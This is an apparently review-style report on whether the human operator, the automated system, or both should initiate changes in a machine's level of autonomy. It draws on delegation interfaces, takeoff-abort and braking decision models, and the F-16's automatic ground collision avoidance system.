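# Who should initiate changes in a machine's autonomy: the human operator, the system, or both

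## What it means to change a machine's autonomy, and which powers are involved

Changing a machine's autonomy means changing how much of a shared task it may do without asking a person. Such changes are common in ordinary equipment. A pilot switches off the autopilot, a car brakes before its driver does, and a scheduling program stops to ask its user whether to move a meeting. Engineers and psychologists have disagreed for decades about who should start these changes.

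Suppose one operator supervises four drones that are searching a valley for a lost walker. Each drone flies itself, but the operator chooses which sector it searches next. A machine's *level of autonomy* is how much of a task it may decide and carry out without a person's input at a given moment, so these drones have a high level for flying and a low one for choosing where to search. The *allocation* is how all the tasks and decisions are divided between the operator and the machines at that moment.

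A drone passes behind a ridge and loses its radio link just as it finishes its sector. The operator is supposed to choose the next sector but can't send the choice to the drone. After thirty seconds without contact, a rule in the drone's software transfers the choice to the drone, which flies on to the neighbouring sector. This is a *transfer of control*, a change of allocation in which a decision or task passes from one party to another. *Initiation* means starting such a change, as distinct from approving it, vetoing it or carrying it out. Here the machine started the change by its own criteria, so it was a *system-initiated change*. The *trigger*, the event or measurement that leads a system to start a change, was the thirty seconds without contact.

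Other rules were possible. Under *human-initiated change*, only the operator may start a transfer. For instance, before the drone reaches the ridge, the operator could tell it to choose its own sectors. Under *mixed-initiative control*, either the operator or the drone may start a transfer. *Negotiated control* is a form of mixed initiative in which one party proposes a change and the other can accept, refuse or amend it before it takes effect. For example, while still in contact, the drone could signal that it was about to lose the link and ask to choose its own sectors. The operator might agree, but only for the near side of the river.

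Under the thirty-second rule, the drone has moved to a neighbouring sector without the operator's knowledge. The operator sends a second drone there, so two machines search one sector while another goes unsearched. If the rule had made the drone circle and wait, those minutes would have been wasted instead. Both losses are *miscoordination costs*, which a team suffers while it waits for a decision or when its members act on different assumptions. When the link returns, the operator orders the drone back, but its software has a rule to finish any sector it has begun. Whichever of the two prevails has *final authority*, the power to settle a disagreement about who should be in control. Letting the drone choose its own sector was an *endorsed allocation* if the operator, knowing the facts and with time to consider them, would have approved of that arrangement.

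The case is simplified, but researchers have built systems for situations much like it. In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) had a few people work with many uncrewed aircraft. A piece of software moved around the group and either collected a human decision or made the decision itself. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) list a failed communication channel among the reasons a human decision may never arrive. They point out that a software agent that hands over a decision and then just waits can fail in its part of a joint action.

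### Five powers

Control over a machine's autonomy involves five powers: proposing a change, deciding whether it happens, vetoing a decision already made, carrying out the change, and settling disagreements. One person can hold all five, but they are often divided among several parties. When an automated car reaches the limit of what it can handle, its software decides that automated driving will end, and the driver carries out the change by taking the wheel. In a drone operation, the operator might propose giving the drones more freedom, and a flight safety officer might have to decide whether to allow it.

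*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) similarly distinguishes assignment (which party performs a task), responsibility (which party answers for the outcome) and authority (which party may alter how the work proceeds, including who does it). A system can reassign a task without reassigning responsibility for it. Our operator still answers for the search after the drone has begun choosing sectors. If the rules also prevent the operator from calling the drone back, the operator is in what the paper, following the researcher David Woods, describes as a double bind, in which one party is responsible for the outcome but another party's authority prevents it from acting.

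A machine can do the same task with these powers divided differently between it and the operator. Under management by permission, the automation needs the operator's consent before it acts. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects, so the operator has a veto but must notice in time to use it. Feigh and colleagues stress that switching between these arrangements changes who has final authority over the task, not who performs it. They also cite a 1985 distinction from electronic warfare between "executive" adaptations, which a system makes with the operator's approval, and "emergency" adaptations, which it makes without that approval.

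Two groups of driving researchers differ on where initiation falls among the five powers. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, hold that a car that merely suggests a change has not initiated it, since the driver still makes the decision. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, define the initiator as the party that requests the change and the receiver as the party that gets the request. The two groups would presumably disagree about whether a car initiates a change when it asks, on an empty motorway, if the driver would like to hand over control. From here on, a proposal counts as initiation if it asks the other party to accept or refuse a specific change. A notice that automated driving is available, which the driver can ignore without consequence, does not count. A party can also initiate a change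 by deciding on it outright, where the rules require nobody's consent.

### Who starts the change, and who has control afterwards

Lu and colleagues sort transfers into four types, according to whether the human or the machine initiates the transfer and which of them is in control afterwards. The driving examples below are theirs, and the drone examples continue the case of the valley.

| Who starts it | Who has control afterwards | In a car | With the drones |
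|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | The driver switches off adaptive cruise control, which had been managing the car's speed | The operator takes manual control of a drone to look under some trees |
| Person | Machine | The driver switches cruise control on, or hands over because of sudden illness | The operator tells a drone to choose its own sectors |
| Machine | Person | The automation meets a situation it cannot handle and warns the driver to take over | A drone cannot plan a safe route through a gorge and passes the flying to the operator |
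| Machine | Machine | The car brakes by itself because the driver has not reacted to another vehicle | The drone behind the ridge begins choosing its own sectors |

A machine can both start a change in autonomy and end up in control. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes one example, the Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over a fighter's flight controls when it detects an imminent collision with terrain. According to the report, the system has saved multiple lives but may make pilots more complacent.

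Lu and colleagues add a third question, whether the transfer is optional or mandatory. A driver may switch on cruise control because they prefer to or because an emergency forces them to. In their account, automation has no preferences and follows decision rules that someone wrote into its software, so every change it starts is mandatory. System-initiated changes in general therefore reflect earlier human decisions. A designer chose the drone's thirty-second rule in advance, without seeing this valley.

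A system can initiate a change that reduces its own autonomy by handing a task back to a person. This can be mistaken for human control, but the person did not choose when to take over. Lu and colleagues give the example of traffic-jam assistants that disengage once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for a set period, between 10 and 30 seconds depending on the manufacturer. The driver then has to steer because a timer ran out. Judged by whose criteria started the change, this is as much a system-initiated change as emergency braking.

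Handing over control is in one respect more dangerous than taking it. Lu and colleagues observe that a party that starts a change in order to take control is usually ready for it, whereas a party that receives control through someone else's decision may not be. They therefore single out transfers in which the initiator and the new controller differ, and they want the party giving up control to make sure that the other is able and prepared to take it. However, their scheme covers only completed transfers, so it leaves out tasks that a machine hands back and nobody picks up. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe do allow for this. They note that an agent that passes a decision to its user by email may be unable to detect whether the user has read the message, and a user who has not read it does not know that the decision is theirs.

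The everyday words for transferring control also obscure who initiated the transfer. Maggi and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers on automated driving and traced the confusion over "takeover" and "handover" to 73 of them. They propose using the two words for parallel halves of every transfer, in which one party hands over control while the other takes it over. Neither word identifies who asked for the change, so they want authors to name the initiator separately.

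### What a change can alter

*Dimensions of adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative interaction* (Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes two sides of autonomy. The descriptive side is what a machine is able to do by itself, and the prescriptive side is what others allow or require it to do. A change in autonomy can therefore alter the machine's capabilities, the possibilities open to it, its permissions or its obligations.

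Permissions are the actions the machine may take. For example, the operator can allow a drone to pick its own sectors but forbid it to cross the ridge. Obligations are the actions it must take, such as reporting its position every minute or turning for home when the battery runs low. A new obligation reduces a machine's freedom even if its permissions stay the same. Capabilities are what the machine is able to do, alone or with help. A thermal camera gives a drone a new capability, which it loses if the camera fails. Possibilities are the actions that circumstances leave open. Fog in the upper valley removes some of them, and a relay aircraft brings others back by restoring the radio link.

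Permissions and obligations change when someone with the authority changes them, directly or through a rule, while capabilities and possibilities can change without anyone deciding anything. When the drone went behind the ridge, the operator still had the right to choose its next sector but could no longer exercise it. This mismatch lasted thirty seconds, until the rule gave permission to the drone, which could already make the choice. Much of the argument over initiation is about whether a person or a machine is better placed to close such gaps. Bradshaw's group built a software component, Kaa, to make these adjustments automatically.

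### What can prompt a system to start a change

A system that may start changes needs something to tell it when. The research literature has five main kinds of trigger.

- Critical events. Designers list in advance the events that will shift control, such as a lost link or, in an example from Feigh and colleagues, the detection of anti-aircraft radar, after which an aircraft's automation starts defensive measures. Such triggers fit well with established tactics. Their weakness, according to Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, is that they take no account of how well the operator is actually doing. An operator with time to spare loses the task just as an overloaded one does.
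- Operator performance. The software compares the operator's results with what it expects and reassigns work when they fall short. Critics object that this takes a massive database of past performance.
- Physiological signals. Bailey and colleagues recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes and computed an index of engagement: twenty times the power in the beta band, divided by the sum of the power in the alpha and theta bands. They calculated it over a sliding window of 20 seconds and updated it every 2 seconds, and used it to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic. Signals like these are available even when an operator is thinking hard and touching nothing, but they are weak, and the methods for interpreting them need retuning for each individual.
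- Models of the operator. Here the software combines the state of the system, outside events and the operator's past behaviour to work out what the person is likely to do or need. It can act before performance drops, provided the model is right.
- The machine's assessment of itself. On-board diagnostics may detect a computer failure, or a robot may register that it is making no progress. This kind of trigger typically leads to handing work back. A fault that the diagnostics miss triggers nothing, and then somebody has to notice it unaided.

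Designers can combine these, or use the time or the machine's location instead. Feigh and colleagues point out that research has paid more attention to what switches automation on than to what switches it off, although autopilots that disengaged unexpectedly have caused accidents.

A trigger can also be something that the operator does for another reason. In a simulated wilderness search described in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009), a supervisor sorted objects that robots had found. Whenever the supervisor marked one as belonging to a missing person, some of the robots began a closer search around it. Although the supervisor acted first, the change in autonomy was system-initiated because a rule in the software made it in response to the classification.

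### One vocabulary for several literatures

Hardin and Goodrich use "adjustable autonomy" for an arrangement in which the supervisor has exclusive control over the machines' level of autonomy. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe use the same phrase for entities that vary their own autonomy, typically software agents that pass decisions to human users when they expect a benefit. In *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents*, Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2006) likewise have the agent choose whether it, a user or another agent will decide. A finding in favour of "adjustable autonomy" may therefore support human initiation in one paper and system initiation in another.

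Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, call automation "adaptable" if the operator sets its level and "adaptive" if the system does. The National Academies follow this usage. But Bailey and colleagues reserve "adaptive" for systems in which both the user and the system can start a change. Others would call such systems "mixed initiative", though Jiang and Arkin (2015) complain that most robotics papers leave that term undefined. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, list half a dozen overlapping labels for attempts to make people and machines cooperate, including function allocation, supervisory control and dynamic task allocation.

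This report uses the terms human-initiated change (adaptable automation), system-initiated change (adaptive automation) and mixed-initiative control, even where the original papers use other terms. Some argue that only the operator should start a change, because the person responsible for the work can then plan around an allocation they chose. Others argue that the system should start it, because a change is often most urgent when the operator is too busy to make it or out of reach. A third group would let either start a change, under rules for when each must ask the other and which one prevails if they disagree.

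## The case for letting the human operator initiate changes

People who would leave changes to the operator usually treat the machine as a subordinate. A manager who assigns a job decides how much freedom the employee has, and can change that later. Christopher Miller, who designs control systems for uncrewed vehicles, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman proposed that people should delegate to automation in a similar way. Gloria Calhoun reviewed the experimental comparisons in 2021 and reported that they generally favoured automation levels set by the operator, though the research was limited. The argument rests on four premises, some of which support a weaker conclusion than its proponents want.

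### Four premises

The operator knows what the work is for. *Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes software from the research institute SRI International for directing teams of agents. The agents can do the whole job alone, but Myers and Morley expect a supervisor's guidance to improve the results in many applications, because few libraries of stored plans match a person's experience and breadth of knowledge. For example, when drones search a valley for a lost walker, the operator may have heard from the walker's sister that he always follows water, which the drones' search pattern doesn't take into account.

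This premise is weak where the machine's designers set the goal. Oppermann, Rashev and Kinshuk, in *Adaptability and Adaptivity in Learning Systems*, recommend user-made changes for office software, whose users have their own documents to write. They prefer system-made changes for tutoring software, because the program follows a teaching plan and students often can't tell how well they have understood the material.

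An operator can also prepare for a change they have chosen. Before taking manual control of a drone, for instance, they can finish a radio call and look at the map. According to the National Academies, researchers expect autonomy levels set by humans to work better because the operator can anticipate and prepare for changes.

Supporters also argue that operators who make the changes themselves stay more aware of the situation. The National Academies agree that letting operators set the level of autonomy can have this effect. But they report that operators are much more likely to lose track of events when a machine takes over a whole function for any length of time, and they make no exception for operators who chose that arrangement. An operator who gave the drones full freedom an hour ago and has been on the radio ever since may know little about them except that they are choosing their own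 sectors.

The remaining premise concerns responsibility. Miller's first requirement for delegation, in *Delegation Architectures*, is that the supervisor keeps overall responsibility for the outcome and the authority to match. If the drones could widen their own freedom, the operator would have to answer for decisions they had never handed over. Unlike the premises about preparation and awareness, this one holds however well or badly the team performs. But it doesn't require the operator to start every change, because an operator who can refuse any change before it takes effect also has authority over it. *Teaming with Technology*, a recent review of research on system-initiated changes, is consistent with this, since it links healthier trust to changes that people can quickly override.

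Oppermann (1994) came to a similar view in *Adaptively supported adaptability* after testing a spreadsheet program that could add menu entries and keyboard shortcuts, or change default settings, to suit the user. People accepted these adaptations if they controlled the timing and content. Making all the adaptations themselves was too demanding, so Oppermann had the program start by suggesting adaptations, explaining the reason for each and how to make it. His findings fit negotiated control better than purely human initiation, though later writers cite him for the distinction between adaptable and adaptive systems.

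### Delegation by plays

If operators are to start every change, starting one has to be easy. Miller and Parasuraman took their method for this from team sports. A team's playbook gives a short name to a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it. When the captain calls the name, the players know roughly what to do and work out the rest as they go.

Miller's software, Playbook, gives the operator and a planning program a shared model of the work, in which large tasks break down into smaller ones. One prototype planned missions for uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator picked one of three mission types, such as "Airfield Denial", and then had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator could then specify particular aircraft, formations or waypoints, or press a "Finish Plan" button to leave the remaining choices to the planning program. As few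 as five selections produced a workable plan for several aircraft.

Applied to the four drones in the valley, the method might go like this:

1. The operator calls a play named "Search area" and outlines the valley on a map. The template already includes taking off, flying to a sector, sweeping it with a camera and returning, so the operator need not mention them.
2. The operator adds constraints. The drones must search the riverbank first and must not cross the ridge, and one drone must stay at base in reserve.
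3. The planner divides the valley among the other three drones and works out their routes. It calculates that three drones cannot cover the whole area before dark. Miller requires a subordinate to report an instruction it can't satisfy, so the planner returns the problem to the operator and leaves the constraints as they were.
4. The operator gives up the reserve. The planner completes the plan with four drones, and they take off.
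5. An hour later, one camera picks up something red under the trees. The operator calls a smaller play, "Inspect", for that drone, and the planner shares out the rest of its sector among the other three.

In the last step, a single command changed the allocation for all four machines. The operator could have taken back more of the decisions by steering the inspecting drone from waypoint to waypoint while the others continued under the original play.

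In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) identifies three ways a supervisor can raise a machine's level of autonomy: delegate a broader task, require it to seek approval less often, or let it use more resources. For approvals, he proposes seven grades of authority, and the grade can differ from one part of a play to the next. The uses in the right-hand column continue the valley example.

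| Grade | What the machine may do | A possible use in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Plan and act without reporting | Choosing an altitude on the way to a sector |
| Inform | Plan and act, but report what it did; the operator cannot overrule it | Turning for home on a low battery |
| Override | Plan and act unless the operator steps in | Moving on to the next sector |
| Approval | Plan, but wait for consent before acting | Descending below the treetops |
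| Recommend | Suggest courses of action; the operator chooses one and decides who carries it out | Picking a landing site for the rescue helicopter |
| Monitor | Comment on a plan that the operator is making | Checking a hand-drawn route against the battery charge |
| None | Nothing | Calling off the search |

Miller warns that with the "override" grade a person may step in too late, or destabilise the system by stepping in at all. Van Tuijn et al. have since described reusable patterns that help designers specify how people and automation exchange information and shift authority over time.

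### Rules the operator sets in advance

A play starts only when somebody calls it. Myers and Morley's framework, TRAC (Taskable Reactive Agent Communities), lets a supervisor specify in advance which decisions the agents must refer to the supervisor, and the agents handle everything else on their own. They built a prototype around a simulated hurricane in Central America, in which agents controlled trucks and helicopters that surveyed damage and responded to emergencies.

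TRAC has two kinds of rule for this purpose. A permission requirement means the agent must get approval before it takes a certain kind of action, such as abandoning a survey task with a priority above 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. A consultation requirement means the agent must leave a certain kind of choice to the supervisor, such as where to put a staging base. The supervisor can limit either rule to particular circumstances and can change the rules while the work is under way. In one of Myers and Morley's examples, the agent must consult about staging bases when it is in radio contact but is free to choose when it is not. A rule like this would have covered the drone behind the ridge.

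The prototype enforces permission requirements as part of each agent's ordinary decision cycle. When a new task or event comes up, the agent finds the stored plans that apply and ranks them. If the top plan needs permission, the agent asks the supervisor. If the supervisor refuses, the agent moves to the next plan and repeats the check until it reaches a plan it may carry out or has none left.

This is still human initiation, even though the software detects the condition and stops to ask. The supervisor wrote the criteria for this particular operation, unlike those in the drone's thirty-second rule, and so initiated the change in advance. The label fits less well when the supervisor has forgotten the rule, or when a colleague on the previous shift wrote it.

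Some policies go further and settle the decision in advance, so nobody has to be present when a request arrives. Miller describes a system for sharing scarce network capacity on a battlefield, in which a commander rates the importance of each kind of request. Weather information in general might get 0.2, while weather information that a reconnaissance task requests from a named satellite for a named division gets 0.8. The software checks each request against these policy statements, typically from the most specific to the most general, and applies the first that matches. Commanders higher up can add their own policies. In Miller's example, a local commander rates a request 0.9, but a superior's rating of 0.5 replaces it. The software then averages the 0.5 with a 0.7 from the top of the hierarchy, which gives 0.6.

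### Too busy to choose

Operators often have the least time to change a machine's autonomy when a change is needed. Suppose two drones report possible sightings while the police are on the radio and fog is coming down the valley. The operator ought to hand over more of the search, but doing so takes attention they don't have. The National Academies accept that operators can become too busy to change levels, and add that having humans set the levels can increase manual workload.

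Choosing a level may also be a burden in calmer conditions. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018), 36 undergraduates picked out short lines and tones from longer ones with an automated aid that was right 90% of the time. They could switch as they liked among four levels, from fully manual to mostly automatic. Another 32 students, who did the same tasks at a single level assigned by the experimenters, told targets from non-targets more accurately.

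Thropp and colleagues suggest that attending to the options and switching between them may have made the students who could choose somewhat less accurate. They add that those students may not have recognised when they needed more help, or may have liked a way of working that didn't suit the task. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the two groups took part in separate experiments and the students who could choose spent some of their time with no aid, which the others could not do. Workload ratings also followed a similar pattern in both experiments, which makes it less likely that choosing was a heavy burden. It is safer to conclude that being allowed to choose did not lead people to the most effective level. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found something comparable in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, where letting operators choose how much information a system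 gave about its workings made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

Most operators who are free to switch between levels of automation seldom do. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pooled five experiments in which 154 participants ran a computer simulation of a complex work environment and could choose from up to six levels. About 95% had one clearly preferred level, which they used more than half the time. Participants strongly favoured intermediate levels over those near either end of the scale. When they did switch, it was usually by a small step.

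When operators don't change a machine's autonomy, the reason could be neglect. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces poor use of automation partly to operators who don't recognise that they have an alternative, and partly to operators who misjudge the value of the alternatives. Oppermann and colleagues cite research in which novices hardly ever used the tools for adapting their software, and experienced users used them only to a limited degree.

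An operator who has found a level of autonomy that works in most conditions has little reason to change it, particularly if each switch takes effort. Preferring intermediate levels is also defensible because, according to the National Academies, they leave people more aware of the situation than full automation does, although the gain is generally too small to make up for being out of the loop.

Thropp's experiment gives some support to the more charitable reading. Students who had to handle lines and tones together spent 41% of their time at the most automated level they could select, compared with 30% when they handled only one of the two. They largely avoided a level that made the person mainly responsible for the left side of the screen and the left earphone, and the machine for the right, perhaps because it forced them to follow two strategies at once. So their choices varied with the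 demands of the task and the awkwardness of the options. However, the double task always came last, when the students may have been tired. They could also pick a level at the start of it, and the experiment did not test whether they would change level in the middle of an emergency.

An experiment could separate neglect from good judgement by changing which level of autonomy is best partway through a task and seeing whether operators switch to it. Counting switches can't separate the two. When the work is steady, consistently preferring one level looks more like a reasonable choice than an oversight, but it isn't evidence that operators will make the rare, large and urgent changes that the objection is about.

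### Quicker commands and earlier decisions

Defenders of human initiation answer that plays let the operator change the level of autonomy quickly. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, points out that the operator can choose how much effort to put into delegating, since calling a play is very quick and only detailed instructions take time. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested the idea with a game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots against an equal number of opponents, using plays, waypoint control or both. The paper reports that the flexible interface improved performance. The National Academies cite this and later work as evidence that Playbook delegation reduces workload, even in unpredictable conditions and in situations the plays don't fit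 well. They still want research on its effect on the operator's awareness, because an operator who hands over large tasks in a queue may be less likely to notice when something needs attention.

Miller concedes that delegating can make more work than it saves, as it can with a poorly trained subordinate. A short command also relies on assumptions that neither side has stated. The drones' planner might produce a plan that nearly drains a battery to finish a sector, when the operator would never have agreed to that. Miller wants software to flag such a plan before it begins, though he expects some surprises from any even moderately complex system. A play shortens the command, but the operator must still notice that a change is needed, which is difficult for someone already overloaded.

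Policies set in advance help the operator notice when a change is needed, because the software watches for the condition. They also let the operator make at least part of the decision at a calmer moment, depending on the rule. If the rule only requires the agent to ask permission, the operator must still answer in the middle of the emergency, possibly along with several other requests. Miller's importance values spare a busy commander this work because they also supply the answer, but they depend on someone having foreseen the kind of situation that arises.

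Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, describe a case that the supervisor had not foreseen. The supervisor has told the agents to take on any medical emergency that involves more than five people, and one occurs while every vehicle is in use. In their account, the agents can only ignore the emergency, which the instruction forbids. The proposed remedy lets the software drop a troublesome instruction or change what the agents are already doing, for instance by freeing a vehicle. Either way, the software decides which of the supervisor's wishes to set aside.

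Myers and Morley say that conflicts of this sort come from instructions about how to carry out tasks, not from permission and consultation requirements. But in their earlier paper they doubted that the human supervisor should always have sole control over autonomy, as the supervisor does in TRAC. They suggested that when following the guidance would interfere with an agent's current goals, the agent might discuss it with the supervisor instead of blindly complying.

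## The case for letting the system initiate changes

The case for system-initiated change starts with emergencies that the operator neither foresaw nor noticed in time to act, when advance rules and quick commands can't help. In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineering researcher at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, questions the principle that only the human operator may decide when a task passes between human and machine. He calls it reasonable but doubts that it is always best.

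Inagaki builds on a 1988 remark by William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive automation, that a person with enough attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no aid. Help is therefore most valuable when the operator is least able to ask for it. A pilot may have only two seconds to react, a drone operator may be handling two sightings and a radio call, and an unconscious pilot can't act at all. If only the operator may start a change, it won't happen in such cases, however good the machine is.

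Tiredness makes the problem worse. Inagaki cites a 1993 experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur, in which tired participants with several tasks to do were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed to use it.

Inagaki's argument also bears on responsibility, the most durable premise for human initiation. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (2012), Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, think it may be unwise to blame an operator for an accident if the operator had all the authority but almost no time to use it. Miller wanted supervisors' authority to match their responsibility, but authority that nobody could use in time doesn't achieve this.

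### Who should abort a take-off

Inagaki's main example is a jet that loses an engine while accelerating down the runway. The pilot must either brake or take off on the remaining power. The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. The pilot should stop if the engine fails below V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing.

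The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop, and start to close the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms similar to those of a failed engine. The pilot must also interpret the cockpit display, since the message "Engine failure" means stop before V1 and go after it.

Inagaki modelled the decision mathematically. In his model, the sensor can give a false alert, the pilot can misjudge the situation or hesitate, and the loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. He compared the expected loss after an alert if the pilot decides with the expected loss if the computer does. The best arrangement changes with the aircraft's speed. The pilot should decide when the speed is far below V1, and the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has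 failed. In between, the answer depends on the situation.

An aircraft moving slowly can still stop safely after a moment's hesitation, but close to V1 the same hesitation can carry it past the point where stopping is safe.

Inagaki showed that if pilots are to keep the decision at every speed, the display must show "Go" or "Abort". But when he tested such display improvements with Takae and Moray in 1999, decisions were less accurate than under an arrangement in which authority moved between pilot and computer. The mathematical result still depends on its assumptions, so applying it to a particular aircraft would require finding out how often the sensors give false alerts and how often pilots hesitate.

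Giving the machine more initiative also worked better in a simulated nuclear emergency. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) modelled the response to a ruptured steam generator tube, including closing a valve to stop coolant flowing through a pipe. The automation either waited for approval, acted unless the operator vetoed it within a limited time, or acted and then informed the operator. The version with a veto had the shortest expected completion time, and the version that acted first put the least mental load on the operator. However, the operators were also simulated, so the results reflect the researchers' estimates of how people perform.

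### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

A machine that detects danger could warn the person and leave the action to them. Inagaki and Sheridan compare this option with automatic action, using a car whose driver has not reacted to hard braking by the vehicle in front. The car's computer must judge whether the situation is unsafe and whether the driver is already braking, and it can be wrong about either. If those errors are independent, the chances of preventing an accident are:

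- with a warning: *d* × *n* × *r*
- with automatic braking: *d* × *n*

Here *d* is the chance that the computer recognises the danger, *n* is the chance that it recognises that the driver is not braking, and *r* is the chance that the driver responds to the warning in time. If, to use invented figures, *d* is 0.95, *n* is 0.98 and *r* is 0.7, a warning prevents the accident 65% of the time and automatic braking prevents it 93% of the time. Automatic braking can't do worse than a warning on this measure, because *r* can't exceed 1. The model assumes that the brakes work and that applying them is enough to avoid the collision.

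A system that warns the driver and one that brakes automatically are equally likely to raise false alarms. A needless warning annoys the driver and may make them distrust the system, while needless emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information, but waiting hurts a warning system more because a late warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

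### When a takeover is worth the false alarms

Whether the machine should act depends on how the harm it prevents compares with the trouble it causes. A simple condition with invented numbers illustrates this trade-off.

Suppose an alarm has sounded, and *p* is the chance that it is right. If the danger is real, the system would avert the harm with probability *s* and the human with probability *h*. *L* is the loss if nobody averts it, and *C* is the cost of a needless takeover. If the system acts, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*C*. If the human keeps control, it is *p*(1 − *h*)*L*. The system should therefore act when

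*p*(*s* − *h*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which is the same as requiring *p* to be greater than *C* / (*C* + (*s* − *h*)*L*).

| Situation | *s* | *h* | *L* | *C* | The alarm must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human often fails and a needless takeover is cheap | 0.95 | 0.50 | 100 | 2 | 4% of the time |
| A needless takeover is expensive | 0.95 | 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 53% of the time |
| The human is nearly as good as the system | 0.95 | 0.93 | 100 | 2 | 50% of the time |
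| Both of these | 0.95 | 0.93 | 100 | 50 | 96% of the time |

In the top row, the system should take over even if it raises 22 false alarms for every real one. If the human is as good as the system, even a perfectly accurate alarm doesn't justify a takeover that has any drawback.

An accurate sensor doesn't guarantee a high *p*, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose one in every 10,000 situations the computer checks is dangerous. A trigger that catches 99% of the dangers and gives a false alarm in only one of every 1,000 safe situations will be right only about 9% of the times it fires. That is high enough for the top row but far too low for the others.

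Designers of real systems make the same trade-off. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, contrast lifts with fighter aircraft. A lift should almost never fail to detect a person between its closing doors, and false alarms matter less because people can usually take the stairs. A fighter's collision avoidance system must keep false alarms very rare, because a needless manoeuvre interrupts the mission.

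The values also change as an emergency develops. By waiting, the system can gather more evidence that the danger is real and that the person won't act, but if it waits too long, it can't prevent the harm either.

### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control only at almost the last moment. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student was turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity and lost consciousness. The aircraft went into a dive, falling from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. A recorded voice in the cockpit said "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up". At about the time of the instructor's third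 call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The warnings could not help a pilot who could not hear them, so *h* in the condition was close to zero. In two other incidents, both over a training range in Nevada, the system began its manoeuvre at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one and 4,000 feet in the other. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

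According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's account, the software combines precise navigation data, the aircraft's performance and an onboard digital terrain map. It works out the path the aircraft would follow during a recovery, and starts the recovery if that path meets the ground plus a safety buffer. The manoeuvre is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull, and it ends as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. Pilots already knew this manoeuvre from training, which Hobbs and colleagues say helped them accept the system.

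The system waits before taking over because its designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance, even though it puts preventing collisions last. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from a society of air safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb with no collision threatening, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would remove all later protection.

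Researchers set the timing of the automatic recovery with a study in 1995. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated the timing and their anxiety. Based on the results, the researchers don't count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late, because an alert pilot would already have acted. By then the alarm is very likely to be right, and a pilot who still hasn't pulled up probably won't.

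The requirements let the pilot interrupt a manoeuvre, start one by hand or turn the system off. For flying very low, the pilot can switch from the normal mode to a "min" mode, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that the team testing an early version initially let pilots override it at any time. Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, said that an override lasting 0.3 seconds could mean losing hundreds of feet of altitude. The team therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. The pilot kept final authority and could still pull up harder or cancel the manoeuvre. Cancelling required pressing a paddle switch or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force, which made it hard to do by accident.

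The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a component it relies on has failed, because a navigation fault might otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

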